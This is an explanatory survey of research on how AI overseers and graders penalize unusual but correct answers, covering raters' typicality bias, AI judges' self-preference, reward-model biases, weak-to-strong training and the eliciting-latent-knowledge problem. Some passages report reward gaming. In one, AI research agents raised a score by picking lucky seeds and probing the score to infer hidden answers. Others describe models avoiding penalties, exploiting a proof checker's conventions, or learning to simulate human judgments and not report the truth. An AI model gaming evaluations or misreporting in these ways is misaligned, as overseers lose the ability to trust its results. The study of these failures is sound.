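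Some repetition in model writing has causes other than raters' preferences. Language models reuse a few character names, such as Elara and Elias, in a large share of their stories. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (Mozo Quesada, Gálvez Rojas and López Valverde, 2026) cites research that traced one model's habit of writing about Elias and a lighthouse to 3,053 stories in its post-training data. A model can learn such a habit by copying examples.

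### Asking for several answers with probabilities

Zhang and colleagues propose a remedy called Verbalized Sampling, which requires no retraining. The user asks for five jokes about coffee and the probability of each, instead of asking for one joke. The researchers reason that a narrowed model gives the most typical response to any request. A request for one joke therefore gets the most common joke, while a request for a distribution of jokes should get one that resembles the range the model learned before post-training.

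When asked several times for a story beginning "Without a goodbye," a model kept writing about a woman named Elara who had vanished, leaving one side of the bed cold. With Verbalized Sampling, it wrote one story about an email from a friend, another about the last star going out and a third about a DJ who collapsed mid-song.

Across poems, stories and jokes, Verbalized Sampling increased an automatic measure of variety by a factor of 1.6 to 2.1. Zhang and colleagues also measured the variety of one 70-billion-parameter model's poems at different stages of training. The base model's poems scored 45.4%. After preference training, the poems scored 10.8% when requested directly and about 30% with Verbalized Sampling, so much of the lost variety was still in the model.

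Verbalized Sampling also helped in mathematics. Zhang and colleagues had two models write 1,000 practice problems each and trained smaller models on the results. The smaller models averaged 32.8% on three math tests before training, 30.6% after training on directly requested problems, and 36.1% after training on problems written with Verbalized Sampling. They averaged 37.5% when the problems came from a version of the method that asked for further batches in the same conversation.

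Part of Verbalized Sampling's benefit comes from asking for several answers. When people rated the variety of jokes from 1 to 4, jokes from direct requests scored 1.83, those from a plain request for five jokes scored 2.93, and those from Verbalized Sampling scored 3.01. Its advantage over a plain list was larger for poems and stories. On questions with many valid answers, *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) found that Verbalized Sampling did about as well as asking for all the answers, or slightly worse.

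Verbalized Sampling also treats each request separately, so the same name can still recur across thousands of stories. Mozo Quesada and colleagues added a record of the names already used. A model writes a story with blanks for the names and proposes five sets of names with probabilities. A program favors sets whose names haven't appeared often. Across 20 models, the chance that two randomly chosen characters shared a name fell from 7.3% to 0.4%. Banning the most common names worked less well because the models began to overuse others.

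These methods leave the ratings unchanged. They can recover an unfamiliar correct answer, but someone still has to recognize that it is correct. If the same rater picks the best of the five, the preference for familiar text can affect the choice again.

### AI judges

Developers increasingly use language models to rate answers. *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri, 2024) compared the verdicts of eight early models with those of people. As a judge, GPT-4 agreed with people 94.5% of the time when they preferred its own answer, but only 42.5% of the time when they preferred the other one.

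To find out why models acting as judges favor their own answers, researchers measured perplexity, which is low when a model can easily predict the text. They couldn't measure it for GPT-4, but most of the other judges favored low-perplexity answers, and four did so more strongly than people did. For most of the judges, this preference was about as strong when another model had written the text. A judge may therefore favor its own answers largely because it can easily predict them.

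In *Who Judges Matters*, Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern among related models. No judge rated its own text, but judges gave models from their own family 6.7 percentage points more support than judges from other families did. Adjusting for human ratings of quality didn't reduce this advantage, but adjusting for how predictable the judge found each answer reduced the measured effect by 61%. This correlation doesn't prove that predictability caused the preference.

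If training makes a model's writing more predictable, it might also make the same model, as a judge, prefer predictable writing. Such a judge would give lower scores to an AI that learned to write more originally. Nik Khah and Bahreini (2026), in *Is the Judge Its Twin?*, tested this with two families of small models, OLMo-2 and Zephyr, whose developers released a copy after each training stage. Every copy wrote short stories and judged 200 pairs of stories by the other family.

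Training did make the models' stories more predictable. Measured by a base model from the other family, the trained models' stories were less surprising per token than those of their own base model, by 7% to 9% for OLMo-2 and 24% to 25% for Zephyr. But in the main estimates, no trained model became even one percentage point more likely to judge the more predictable of two stories to be the better one. The data are compatible with an increase of up to 2.7 points for an average pair and about 5 points for the pairs that differed most.

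OLMo-2's base model already slightly preferred predictable stories, by about 2.5 points for an average pair. Some of the preference for familiar text may therefore come from learning to predict text, before any human ratings. The study covers only two small model families and ten story prompts, so larger judges may behave differently.

Training also made the judges more sensitive to story length and to which story came first, and "creative" stopped working as a criterion. When Nik Khah and Bahreini asked one Zephyr judge which text was more creative, it chose a story's words in random order over the story itself 87% of the time, but it chose the intact story 88% of the time when they asked which was better. An overseer who wants to reward originality therefore can't just ask such a judge which text is more creative.

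### Surface features in reward models

Reward models can also strengthen a weak preference in the ratings. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) rewrote answers to exaggerate one of five features common in chatbot text: length, lists, jargon, flattery and vagueness. They then had people and reward models choose between versions with more and less of the feature.

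On average, the features correlated at +0.36 with the reward models' choices and −0.12 with people's choices. Reward models and AI judges together disagreed with the human majority in 39.4% of comparisons. For jargon and vagueness, the reward models disagreed more than half the time.

The reward models' training data contained milder versions of some of these preferences. People chose the answer with a list 65.5% of the time when only one of the two had one, and the answer with jargon 54.4% of the time when only one used it. A reward model can easily detect such features and may rely on them when it can't tell which answer has better content.

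Bharadwaj and colleagues then added training examples in which a rejected answer had been rewritten to contain more of a feature. This reduced the reward models' average disagreement with people from 39.4% to 32.5% without lowering their scores on a standard test, but disagreement rose slightly for lists and flattery, where the correction went too far.

Efforts to stop reward models from favoring long answers can also overcorrect. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, tested five reward models on school math problems with short and long versions of the same correct answer. An older model favored the long versions, but several newer ones, whose developers had tried to remove that preference, sometimes chose a short wrong answer over a long correct one.

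Hedging had a similar effect. When a correct answer began by admitting uncertainty, the models' accuracy in picking it over wrong answers fell by an average of 22.6%. These are false corrections, because the reward model penalizes a correct answer for how it is written.

Fein and colleagues also compared rewards with how closely an answer matched the style of each of ten language models. The correlations averaged only about 0.1 in absolute value. Some were as large as 0.4, but they were a mix of positive and negative, so a reward model may penalize one familiar style while rewarding another.

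### When predictable text really is better

A preference for predictable text is partly justified if improbable text is often worse. Nik Khah and Bahreini saw this when they tried to create pairs of stories that were equally good but differed in predictability. They used one Zephyr model and three methods:

- **Asking for an improbable story.** The stories didn't become less predictable. The model tended to write melodrama, such as stories about apocalypses and last phone calls.
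- **Making the model's word choices more random.** The stories became much less predictable but also less coherent. The authors, who didn't know which stories were which, gave four of them coherence scores of 2, 3, 4 and 4 out of 5. The four ordinary stories all scored 5.
- **Pairing ordinary stories that happened to differ.** Two of the four less predictable stories scored 1 and 2 because they contradicted themselves. Another scored 4.5, and the authors preferred it to its more predictable partner.

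Across the last two methods, the authors judged the more predictable story better in six of eight pairs. A judge who preferred those six stories would be responding to real flaws in the others. The sample is tiny, and four of the pairs were deliberately extreme, but it shows why a correlation between predictability and ratings doesn't establish a bias. Zhang and colleagues matched their answers for correctness, but not for coherence or style.

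Trained models are sometimes too varied rather than too uniform. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (Skobelev, Fithian and Han, 2026) reports the ratio of how often two answers from a model match to how often two answers from people match. A ratio of 1 means the model is as varied as people, and a higher ratio means it is too uniform. Before further training, three of the four models had typical ratios of 1.6 to 2.9 on survey questions. For computer programs, where the paper measured similarity instead of exact matches, the ratios ranged from 0.74 to 1.64, so some models were too varied.

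Training on more human examples moved the ratios toward 1, whether they started above or below it. This shows that language models don't have to be too uniform. But these models were trained to imitate people's answers, not to earn high ratings. Collecting more ratings from people with the same taste wouldn't remove a bias in that taste.

### Correct but unusual solutions

Typicality bias is only weak evidence that raters punish correct but unusual solutions. The HelpSteer raters chose between answers they considered equally correct, so their choices don't show that they would reject a correct answer for being unusual. A text's probability also depends more on its wording than on its ideas.

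Suppose a 500-token proof depends on one surprising idea that takes 20 tokens to state, and the log-probability of each of those tokens is 3 nats lower than in a standard proof. If everything else is equally predictable, the average log-probability per token falls by only 0.12. With $\alpha=0.57$, the reward falls by about 0.07, so raters would still choose the unusual proof 48% of the time over an equally good standard one.

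Training can magnify this small difference. At $\beta=0.1$, a reward gap of 0.07 halves the unusual proof's odds, and at $\beta=0.01$ it divides them by about 900. But the bias matters mainly when the two proofs are otherwise tied. At either setting, an advantage of 0.1 in true quality would outweigh it.

Proof grading provides more direct evidence. In *When LLMs Help -- and Hurt -- Teaching Assistants in Proof-Based Courses* (2026), a language model graded students' proofs alongside human teaching assistants. It sometimes gave a proof a lower grade because the approach was very different from the instructor's solution. This penalizes deviation rather than error, but the study did not measure how often it happened. The model also graded harshly for other reasons, such as treating minor mistakes as major ones and expecting more explicit reasoning.

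A reference solution can still make grading more accurate. *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* (2025) compared an AI grader with and without reference solutions and marking schemes. Without them, the grader overrated weak proofs by an average of 1.7 points. With them, it gave strong proofs 0.8 points more. Most of the largest disagreements involved polished proofs with serious logical errors. The grader also gave almost no credit to some correct proofs because the writer had first tried a failed approach, which again penalizes the form of the proof.

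Grading instructions can change how heavily an unusual method is penalized. One set of instructions reproduced in *QED-Nano* (2026) allows different techniques and describes the reference solution as "an anchor for sufficiency, not exclusivity." The rules in *RefGrader* (2025) also accept alternative steps, but give no credit for an incomplete one, even if its main insight is correct.

For *The Open Proof Corpus* (2025), human judges had to fail any proof that cited a "non-existing or unpopular" theorem they couldn't quickly find online. The rule guards against invented theorems, which language models can easily produce, but it also fails proofs that cite true but obscure ones. It explicitly penalizes deviation because checking takes time.

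Reward models that score each step of a solution seem to make the opposite mistake more often. *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models* (2026) reports that these models often give high scores to plausible but wrong steps. One reason is that their training data contain more correct steps than wrong ones, since even failed solutions usually have many correct steps before the first serious error. *CoLD* (2025) finds that longer steps also get higher scores, regardless of how good the reasoning is. In the first section's table, these are familiar errors that the overseer lets through.

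Step scores can indirectly discourage unusual solutions. In *Unlocking Multimodal Mathematical Reasoning via Process Reward Model* (2025), models trained on such scores learned to write cautious analyses and short answers that gave the reward model little to mark down, and they often reached the wrong answer. The simulated moon lander trained with RLIF similarly avoided corrections by never landing. A model that avoids penalties this way will rarely attempt an unusual solution, even one the reward model would have scored fairly.

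## Models trained on labels from a weaker supervisor

When a rater marks down an unusual answer, researchers often can't tell whether the rater was wrong, because they have no better judge. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), Burns, Izmailov and colleagues at OpenAI avoided this problem by using a small language model as the overseer on tasks with known answers. They trained a large model on the small model's answers, withheld the true answers from the large model, and used them to score it. The small model was meant to stand in for people who supervise AI systems more capable than themselves.

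The experiment had three steps:

1. Train a small model, the supervisor, on true answers to half of the questions. It then answers the other half, and these answers are the weak labels.
2. Train a larger model, the student, on the weak labels.
3. Train another copy of the larger model on the true answers. Its accuracy is the ceiling.

The second step penalizes deviation. The student's training loss grows as its answers move away from the supervisor's, regardless of which is right.

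The main measure is the performance gap recovered, or PGR:

$$\mathrm{PGR}=\frac{\text{student}-\text{supervisor}}{\text{ceiling}-\text{supervisor}}.$$

Suppose the supervisor gets 60% of the questions right, the ceiling is 90%, and the student gets 75%. The PGR is then 15/30, or 0.5. A student that imitated the supervisor perfectly would also get 60%, for a PGR of 0.

The models belonged to the GPT-4 family, and the largest took about ten million times as much computing power to pretrain as the smallest.

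| Task | What the supervisor labeled | PGR with plain training |
|---|---|---|
| 22 language tasks | Yes-or-no questions on topics such as ethics and common sense | Above 0.2 even with very weak supervisors, and often above 0.5 for the largest students |
| Chess puzzles | The best first move | Near 0 with the smallest supervisors, up to more than 0.4 when the two models were close in size |
| Reward modeling | Which of two chatbot answers people preferred | Usually about 0.1, and almost never above 0.2 |

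Students almost always beat their supervisors. But in chess, training on labels from much weaker supervisors left some students solving fewer puzzles than the same model did with no puzzle training.

The reward modeling result matters most for RLHF, but the "true" answers in that experiment were human preferences, so a student could raise its PGR by learning the raters' bias toward familiar text.

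### Copied errors

Burns and colleagues also measured how often the student gave the same answer as the supervisor. If a supervisor is right on 70% of questions and the student agrees with it only when it is right, they can agree on at most 70%. With plain training, students often agreed with the supervisor on noticeably more questions than it answered correctly, so they must have shared some of its errors.

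Suppose the supervisor answers 1,000 yes-or-no questions and gets 700 right. The student agrees with 665 of the right answers and 210 of the 300 wrong ones. It has corrected 90 errors and added 35 of its own, so its accuracy is 75.5% and its agreement with the supervisor is 87.5%.

Two models can share an error without one copying the other, because the same question may be hard for both. Changes in accuracy during training are better evidence of copying. When the student was much larger than the supervisor, its accuracy often rose and then fell during the first pass through the data, as it began to fit the supervisor's mistakes. Stopping at the peak would have raised the PGR on language tasks by about 15 percentage points, but finding the peak requires the true answers.

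Larger students agreed with the supervisor's errors less often than smaller ones did, although they had more capacity to learn them. This is encouraging, but Burns and colleagues warn that it may not hold for human supervisors, because a model trained on vast amounts of human text may be very good at predicting human mistakes.

### The confidence loss

To reduce copying, Burns and colleagues let the student keep some answers that contradicted the labels. Let $f$ be the student's probability that the answer is yes, $f_w$ the supervisor's, and $\hat f$ the student's own answer rounded to 0 or 1. The confidence loss is

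$$(1-\alpha)\,\mathrm{CE}(f,f_w)+\alpha\,\mathrm{CE}(f,\hat f),$$

where CE is cross-entropy, a standard measure of how badly a prediction fits a target. This is the same as training the student toward the target $(1-\alpha)f_w+\alpha\hat f$. For the largest students, $\alpha$ rose from 0 to 0.75 over the first fifth of training and then stayed there.

Suppose the student gives yes a probability of 0.9 and the supervisor gives it 0.2. Plain training pulls the student toward 0.2. With $\alpha=0.75$, the target is $0.25\times0.2+0.75\times1=0.8$, so the student still answers yes, with a slightly lower probability.

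With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, the median PGR on language tasks rose from about 0.25 to nearly 0.8. Students agreed with the supervisor less, mainly because they copied fewer of its errors. In a few cases, the student matched the true answers more often than it matched the labels it had trained on.

The confidence loss did slightly worse than plain training for smaller students, and on some datasets it helped little or hurt. It also depends on knowing roughly how many answers should be yes. The researchers had balanced their datasets, so they set the rounding threshold so that exactly half of each batch counted as yes. Confidence losses worked poorly without this adjustment or when one answer was much more common than the other.

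The loss can also reinforce the student's own errors. Suppose the correct answer is no, but the student gives yes a probability of 0.6 and the supervisor gives it only 0.2. If the student's answer rounds to yes, the target is 0.8, so training makes the student more confident in its mistake. Even if the supervisor were certain that the answer is no, the target would be 0.75. With a rounding threshold of 0.5, a label can directly reverse an answer only while $\alpha$ is below 0.5, which is about the first 13% of training. After that, the student's answer can change only through what it learns from other questions.

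The confidence loss replaces part of the penalty for deviating from the supervisor with a penalty for deviating from the student's current predictions. This helps when the student is usually right on the questions where its predictions differ from the supervisor's labels.

### Random and systematic errors

The harm from wrong labels depends on whether the student can predict the mistakes. Suppose raters score an unfamiliar but correct proof with a bias $b$ and a random spread $\sigma$. If a trainer averages $n$ independent ratings, the expected squared error is

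$$b^2+\frac{\sigma^2}{n}.$$

If ratings are 1 point too low on average, with a standard deviation of 2 points, the expected squared error is 5 for a single rating, 1.04 for the average of 100 ratings and 1.0004 for the average of 10,000. Averaging removes the random error, but the result approaches a score that is still 1 point too low.

The same is true of yes-or-no labels. If 30% of labels are wrong at random, there is a more than 99.99% chance that most labels on 100 similar questions are right. But if all the wrong labels are on one recognizable kind of question, each additional label on that kind of question reinforces the mistake.

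Burns and colleagues tested this on science questions. In one experiment, each supervisor used only some of the features available to its student, so the student could reproduce the supervisor's answers exactly. These students hardly improved on their supervisors. When the researchers instead placed the same number of errors at random, students became substantially more accurate than their labels. On the language tasks, students also learned the errors much faster when the researchers put them all on the longest questions.

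Unlike random errors, an overseer's dislike of unfamiliar answers raises the conformity threshold. This dislike is a systematic error, because a model can learn to recognize which answers will look unfamiliar to the overseer. Collecting more labels from the same overseer only makes the model better at avoiding those answers.

### When disagreement is an improvement

Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur (2024), in *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, prove that under certain conditions the student's disagreement with its supervisor guarantees an improvement. They measure the difference between two models by the average squared difference between their answers. The misfit is the difference that remains between the student and the supervisor after training. Then

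$$\text{student's error}\;\le\;\text{supervisor's error}-\text{misfit}.$$

If the supervisor's error is 5 and the misfit is 2, the student's error is at most 3.

The proof is geometric and represents each model as a point. It assumes that the set of models the student could become includes the truth and is convex, meaning it contains every mixture of any two of its members. Training moves the student to the point in this set closest to the supervisor. The lines from the student to the supervisor and to the truth must then form an angle of at least 90 degrees, since otherwise a small step toward the truth would also bring the student closer to the supervisor. In a triangle with such an angle, the square of the longest side, here the one from the supervisor to the truth, is at least the sum of the squares of the other two, which gives the inequality.

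In experiments with synthetic data and predictions of molecular properties, the improvement was close to the misfit. The guarantee is only approximate when the student can't represent the truth exactly or has limited data. For the best student on one molecular dataset, the supervisor's error minus the misfit was 0.90, but the student's actual error was 1.07.

The misfit is the part of the supervisor's labels that the student couldn't learn, so a student able to reproduce every error gets no guaranteed improvement. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) lists the advantages that earlier theories give the student, such as greater capacity, stronger limits on how closely it fits the labels, or stopping training early. With the right advantage, the improvement can be large. *Quadratic Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Networks via Random Matrix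 Theory* (Oliveira and Paquette, 2026) shows that in a simplified kind of network the student's error can shrink as the square of the supervisor's, though in other conditions the student doesn't improve on the supervisor at all. In a related setting, *Improved Scaling Laws via Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Ridge Regression* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) finds that a student can learn at the best possible rate even if more data doesn't improve its supervisor.

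When Charikar and colleagues swapped the models' roles, so that the better one labeled data for the worse one, the student's disagreement with those labels (the misfit) measured how much accuracy it lost.

In *Accuracy Is Not Value*, Li and Cai (2026) construct an example in which no amount of unlabeled data can show whether the student has improved. Each question has three features, $u$, $z$ and $v$, which are independently $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability. The supervisor's label is $2u+z+v$. The student can't use $v$, so it learns $2u+z$. The true answer is either $\tfrac12u+v$ or its negative.

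| True answer | Supervisor's squared error | Student's squared error |
|---|---|---|
| $\tfrac12u+v$ | 3.25 | 4.25 |
| $-\tfrac12u-v$ | 11.25 | 8.25 |

The supervisor, the student and their disagreement are the same in both rows, but the student has dropped something true in the first row and something false in the second. One reliable true answer would be enough to tell which row applies. More generally, Li and Cai show that the number of true answers needed to choose among supervisors depends on how many differences the unlabeled data leave unresolved, not on the size of the student's internal representation.

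### Errors that models share

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured how often models make the same mistakes after allowing for agreement by chance. For yes-or-no questions, their measure can be calculated as

$$\kappa=\frac{\text{observed agreement}-\text{chance agreement}}{1-\text{chance agreement}}.$$

If two models are each right 90% of the time and their errors are independent, they will both be right on 81% of questions and both wrong on 1%, so they will agree on 82% by chance. If they actually agree on 91%, $\kappa$ is 0.09/0.18, or 0.5.

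Across 12 pairs of models and 15 language tasks, student models improved more when their errors were less similar to the supervisor's. The correlation between similarity and improvement was −0.85, but it weakened to −0.35 after adjusting for the accuracy gap between the two models, so much of the raw correlation probably reflects that gap. Because these are correlations, making two models less alike might not cause a larger improvement.

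Goel and colleagues also looked at questions that either only the supervisor or only the copy of the strong model trained on true answers got right. When only the strong copy was right, the student was right 71.9% of the time, so it had often departed from a wrong label. When only the supervisor was right, the student was right 42.2% of the time. The researchers attribute the second figure to knowledge the student gained from the supervisor, though some of these answers may have been lucky guesses.

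The ceiling used to calculate PGR is therefore not a true upper limit. The strong copy trained on true answers scored 86.3% on average, but a student that correctly answered every question that either model got right would have scored 89.2%. A trainer who lets a strong student ignore its supervisor would lose some of that additional knowledge.

Shared errors also weaken supervision by several models. Two overseers that each miss 10% of a system's mistakes will both miss only 1% if their misses are independent, but the full 10% if they have the same blind spots. Goel and colleagues compared 130 models from a public leaderboard and found that more capable models tended to make more similar mistakes. They also found that AI judges gave higher scores to models whose errors resembled the judges' own, even after adjusting for accuracy.

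### Stronger results in 2026

Later methods try to estimate which labels are wrong. Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi (2026), in *Trust Functions*, trained a small network to predict from the supervisor's internal activity whether its answer was correct. They then trained students only on the labels the network rated most likely to be correct.

On multiple-choice questions, a 14-billion-parameter student trained on labels from a supervisor that scored 52.6% reached 87.1%, compared with 87.0% when trained on true answers. But the student scored 79.4% before this training, which already corresponds to a PGR of 0.78, so a high PGR can mostly reflect the student's initial accuracy. Uzunoğlu and colleagues instead measure progress from the untrained student, and find that training on unfiltered labels recovered 87% of the possible improvement and training on filtered labels recovered 101%.

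In chess, the largest student solved 44.1% of test puzzles when trained on filtered labels and 39.9% when trained on the puzzle database's own answers. About 5% of the filtered moves differed from the database's solution. A chess engine often rated these moves as stronger, and many led to checkmate, so some of them would have been wrongly "corrected" by using the database's answers. When the researchers replaced these moves with the database's answers, the student's score fell only to 43.6%, which suggests that choosing good examples mattered more than finding solutions the database didn't list.

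The filter needs some true answers for its own training, and it works less well when the type of task changes. It also favored easier puzzles, so it may discard correct solutions to hard ones.

AI agents have also searched for better training methods. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues had nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 try to raise the PGR on a dataset of human preferences between chatbot answers. Two researchers had spent seven days tuning earlier methods and reached 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 in five days, for about $18,000.

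One of the agents' methods, with a PGR of 0.78, combines the student's opinion with each label, giving the label more weight when the supervisor seems more reliable on that kind of question. Suppose the student gives answer A a probability of 80%, but the label says B. If labels like this one are right 60% of the time, Bayes' rule gives A odds of $\frac{0.8}{0.2}\times\frac{0.4}{0.6}$, or a probability of about 73%. If they are right 90% of the time, A's probability falls to about 31%.

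The 0.97 probably overstates what would be possible without true answers. The students didn't train on them, but the agents could submit unlimited attempts and see the PGR for each one, which depends on the true answers. Some agents picked lucky random seeds, and some changed one prediction at a time to work out the correct answer from the score.

According to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), the best method also reached 0.94 on checking math answers and 0.47 on checking code. The second-best reached 0.75 on math but worsened results on code, where the student's initial predictions, on which it relied heavily, were much less accurate. The confidence loss can entrench errors because of the same weakness. When Wen and colleagues tried one of the top methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system, the improvement was within noise.

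### When the truthful answer costs more

In all these experiments, someone knew the true answers and could tell which disagreements were improvements. In 2021, the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit research group, described a worst case in which nobody knows them. In ARC's *Eliciting latent knowledge*, an AI model predicts what security cameras will show if it carries out a plan, such as one for protecting a diamond. Some plans tamper with the cameras, so the footage looks fine even though the diamond is gone. The model may internally represent that the diamond is gone, and ARC asks how to train it to report such information.

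Suppose a trainer adds a part called a reporter, which answers the question "Is the diamond still there?" A person who has seen only the footage marks which answers are correct. According to *Prizes for ELK proposals*, the reporter might learn "direct translation," which puts the model's own knowledge into human terms, or it might learn a "human simulator," which works out what a person would conclude from the footage.

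This invented example has 1,000 labeled cases:

| Diamond | Footage | Human label | Cases | Penalties for the truthful reporter | Penalties for the human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | Looks safe | Safe | 700 | 0 | 0 |
| Gone | Looks gone | Gone | 200 | 0 | 0 |
| Gone | Looks safe | Safe | 60 | 60 | 0 |
| Safe | Looks gone | Gone | 40 | 40 | 0 |

The truthful reporter receives 100 penalties despite always being right, while the human simulator receives none for its 100 wrong answers. Because the human's errors are systematic, a dataset a thousand times larger would contain a thousand times as many of these penalties.

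If the trainer could find and remove the 100 mislabeled cases, both reporters would score perfectly, so the labels would not favor the truthful one. Training might still produce the human simulator if it were easier to learn, and its errors would appear only later, when a camera failed in a way that nobody noticed.

Researchers have proposed several remedies:

- **Reward variable answers.** A person who sees only the footage gives the same answer whatever is happening off camera, so a trainer could favor reporters whose answers vary more with the model's internal state. ARC's *ELK prize results* gives a counterexample. The reporter could use that internal state as a source of random numbers and invent a different plausible story each time.
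- **Give the human more information.** Extra sensors, AI assistants or debates between AI systems can reduce the number of mislabeled cases. The truthful reporter still loses wherever the better-informed person is wrong.
- **Require consistent answers.** One of the agents' methods, with a PGR of 0.93, looked for a pattern in the student's internal activity that gave consistent verdicts on pairs of answers. But a simulated person's mistaken beliefs can be consistent too.

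ARC presented the problem as open, and none of these remedies solves the worst case. Ordinary training may still produce a truthful reporter, just as many students learned to answer better than their supervisors. But those supervisors' errors seem to have been hard to imitate. Burns and colleagues made imitation trivial by adding the supervisor's answer to each question, in the form "I think this is correct. What do you think?" The average PGR fell from about 0.2 to 0.002 with plain training, and from about 0.8 to 0.05 with the confidence loss.

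## Grading results instead of steps in mathematics, science and agent tasks

A trainer can also ignore the overseer's expectations and score only whether the system reached the right result. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) tested AI agents this way on 50 unpublished calculations from current physics research. A typical problem would take a world expert about a day or less without AI. Each problem's answer was a number or a short list of numbers that would be hard to guess, and the grader compared the agent's answer with an expert's.

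The best agent, which used OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, got 49 of the 50 problems right for under $3 each on average. It could search the literature and write its own code, and its score didn't depend on the method it chose.

### Errors in the answer key

The agent's score was lower at first because Chandra and colleagues counted several more of its answers as mistakes when they differed from the experts' answers. When they reviewed these cases with the experts, they found subtle errors in the original solutions. After the experts corrected their work, the agent's answer was right in every case. A trainer using the original answer key would have penalized the agent for correct answers where the experts had made mistakes.

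Some problems were also ambiguous. Two questions did not specify a convention, so the answer key now accepts the conventions the agents chose. The one problem the agent failed showed a curve and asked for a differential equation that produces it. No other agent solved it either, and the intended solution fits the question's wording only loosely.

Reviewing disagreements misses any error that the expert and the AI share, because their answers match and nobody rechecks them. A correct number can also come from a faulty derivation. *PHYRD* (2026), another set of physics problems, warns that numerical agreement alone doesn't show that an analytical argument is valid.

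In *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026) checked answer keys on a larger scale. Physicists reviewed 308 cases from six physics benchmarks in which the model's answers appeared wrong. They attributed 194 cases to a faulty question or reference answer, 95 to the grading program and only 19 to the model's own mistakes. In one case, the model gave the tension in a rope as $P/(3\sqrt6)$ and the answer key gave $\sqrt6P/18$. The two are equal, but the grading program gave the model no credit.

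The 94% share of cases that weren't the model's fault isn't a general rate of false corrections, because for four of the benchmarks the physicists reviewed only questions that the model had failed on every attempt, and flawed questions are especially likely to be among those. They also didn't look for wrong answers that the benchmarks had accepted. Still, Ansari and colleagues warn that training a model to score well on such benchmarks could penalize correct reasoning. An overseer who grades only results doesn't penalize the model for its choice of method, but can still be wrong about which results are correct.

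### Proofs that a computer can check

In mathematics, a trainer can grade proofs without an answer key by using Lean, a programming language for writing theorems and proofs. A small program called the kernel checks that every step follows from axioms, definitions and earlier theorems according to fixed rules, and Lean rejects the proof if any step fails.

Lean checks that every step of a proof is valid, but it doesn't compare the steps with those a mathematician would have chosen. It therefore accepts any valid proof, however strange.

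In 2026, an AI proof with a Lean version settled what Chandra and colleagues call the "dying percolation conjecture". The conjecture concerns an infinite grid in which each link between neighboring points is open with probability $p$. Below a critical value of $p$, every connected cluster of open links is finite, while above it there is an infinite one. The conjecture is that there is no infinite cluster exactly at the critical value. Mathematicians had proved this for two dimensions and for high dimensions, but not for three. The AI proof covers every dimension from two up.

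People still have to check that the formal statement means what they intended. For example, no number has a reciprocal of 0 in ordinary mathematics, but Lean's standard library defines 1/0 as 0 for convenience, so Lean accepts a proof that such a number exists. An AI rewarded for proving a badly written statement could earn full marks by exploiting a convention like this.

### Grading each step

Most tasks have no equivalent of Lean, so a trainer who wants to grade the reasoning needs people or a trained model to do it. Grading each step of a solution is called process supervision, and grading only the whole attempt is called outcome supervision.

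*Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022) compared the two kinds of feedback on grade school math problems. Some models learned to copy human solutions step by step, while others learned only from whether their final answers were right. The last column of the table gives the share of solutions with a correct final answer that contained at least one wrong step.

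| Training | How it chose among 96 attempts | Wrong final answers | Correct answers with a wrong step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying human solutions | Most common answer | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| Rewarding correct final answers | Most common answer | 23.5% | 19.8% |
| Copying human solutions | Reward model | 14.8% | 4.4% |
| Rewarding correct final answers | Reward model | 16.6% | 12.4% |

The models trained on final answers were right almost as often, even though they were given only five worked solutions, but they reached more of their correct answers through faulty reasoning. The size of that difference is uncertain because human raters often disagreed about the steps. The 19.8% figure for faulty reasoning would be 7.9% if both raters had to find a mistake and 31.7% if one was enough.

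Training a model to copy human solutions penalizes deviation, because it treats any other route as worse. Uesato and colleagues also tried a method closer to penalizing error, in which people marked the first major mistake in solutions the model had written. A step counted as a mistake if it was false or if the model would have to undo it to reach the right answer, so an unusual but sound step passed. Using a reward model trained on these marks resulted in 14.1% wrong final answers and 3.5% faulty reasoning, slightly better than the results in the third row of the table.

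Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023), in *Let's Verify Step by Step*, found a larger benefit from grading steps on harder math problems. They trained reward models to pick the best of many solutions, and those trained on step grades did better than those trained on result grades at every amount of data. To make the comparison affordable, they used a large reward model instead of people to grade the steps. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023) puts the gain from step grades at about 8%.

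### How reliable are step grades?

Newer models make mistakes that are harder to locate. In *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026) collected three leading models' solutions to difficult physics questions, 237 in total. Of the 154 solutions with a correct answer, 24 contained a false step, and result-based grading would have rewarded all 24.

Step-based grading might not have corrected them accurately either. Physicists and a pair of AI models reviewed the solutions separately. When both reviews found an error in a solution, the first false step was the same in both only 51.4% of the time.

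Yeadon and colleagues then asked seven AI judges to look for errors in 50 sound solutions. Telling the judges that a wrong answer was correct raised the share of solutions they marked as flawed by 58 percentage points. In 83% of the newly marked cases, the judges put the supposed error in the middle of the reasoning. These false corrections would look convincing because each one points to a specific step. An overseer who is sure of the wrong answer may make similar false corrections.

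The judges also accepted too many flawed solutions when the wrong answer matched the one they had been given. They marked these solutions as flawed 66 percentage points less often than when they had the true answer. Having the true answer didn't help them find errors in solutions that reached it by faulty reasoning.

### Training without human solutions

The Chinese company DeepSeek avoided grading steps almost entirely. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), later published in *Nature*, describes a model called R1-Zero that trained on math, coding and logic problems. A program set the reward by checking the final answers and running the code. The only other reward was for separating the reasoning from the answer in a fixed format.

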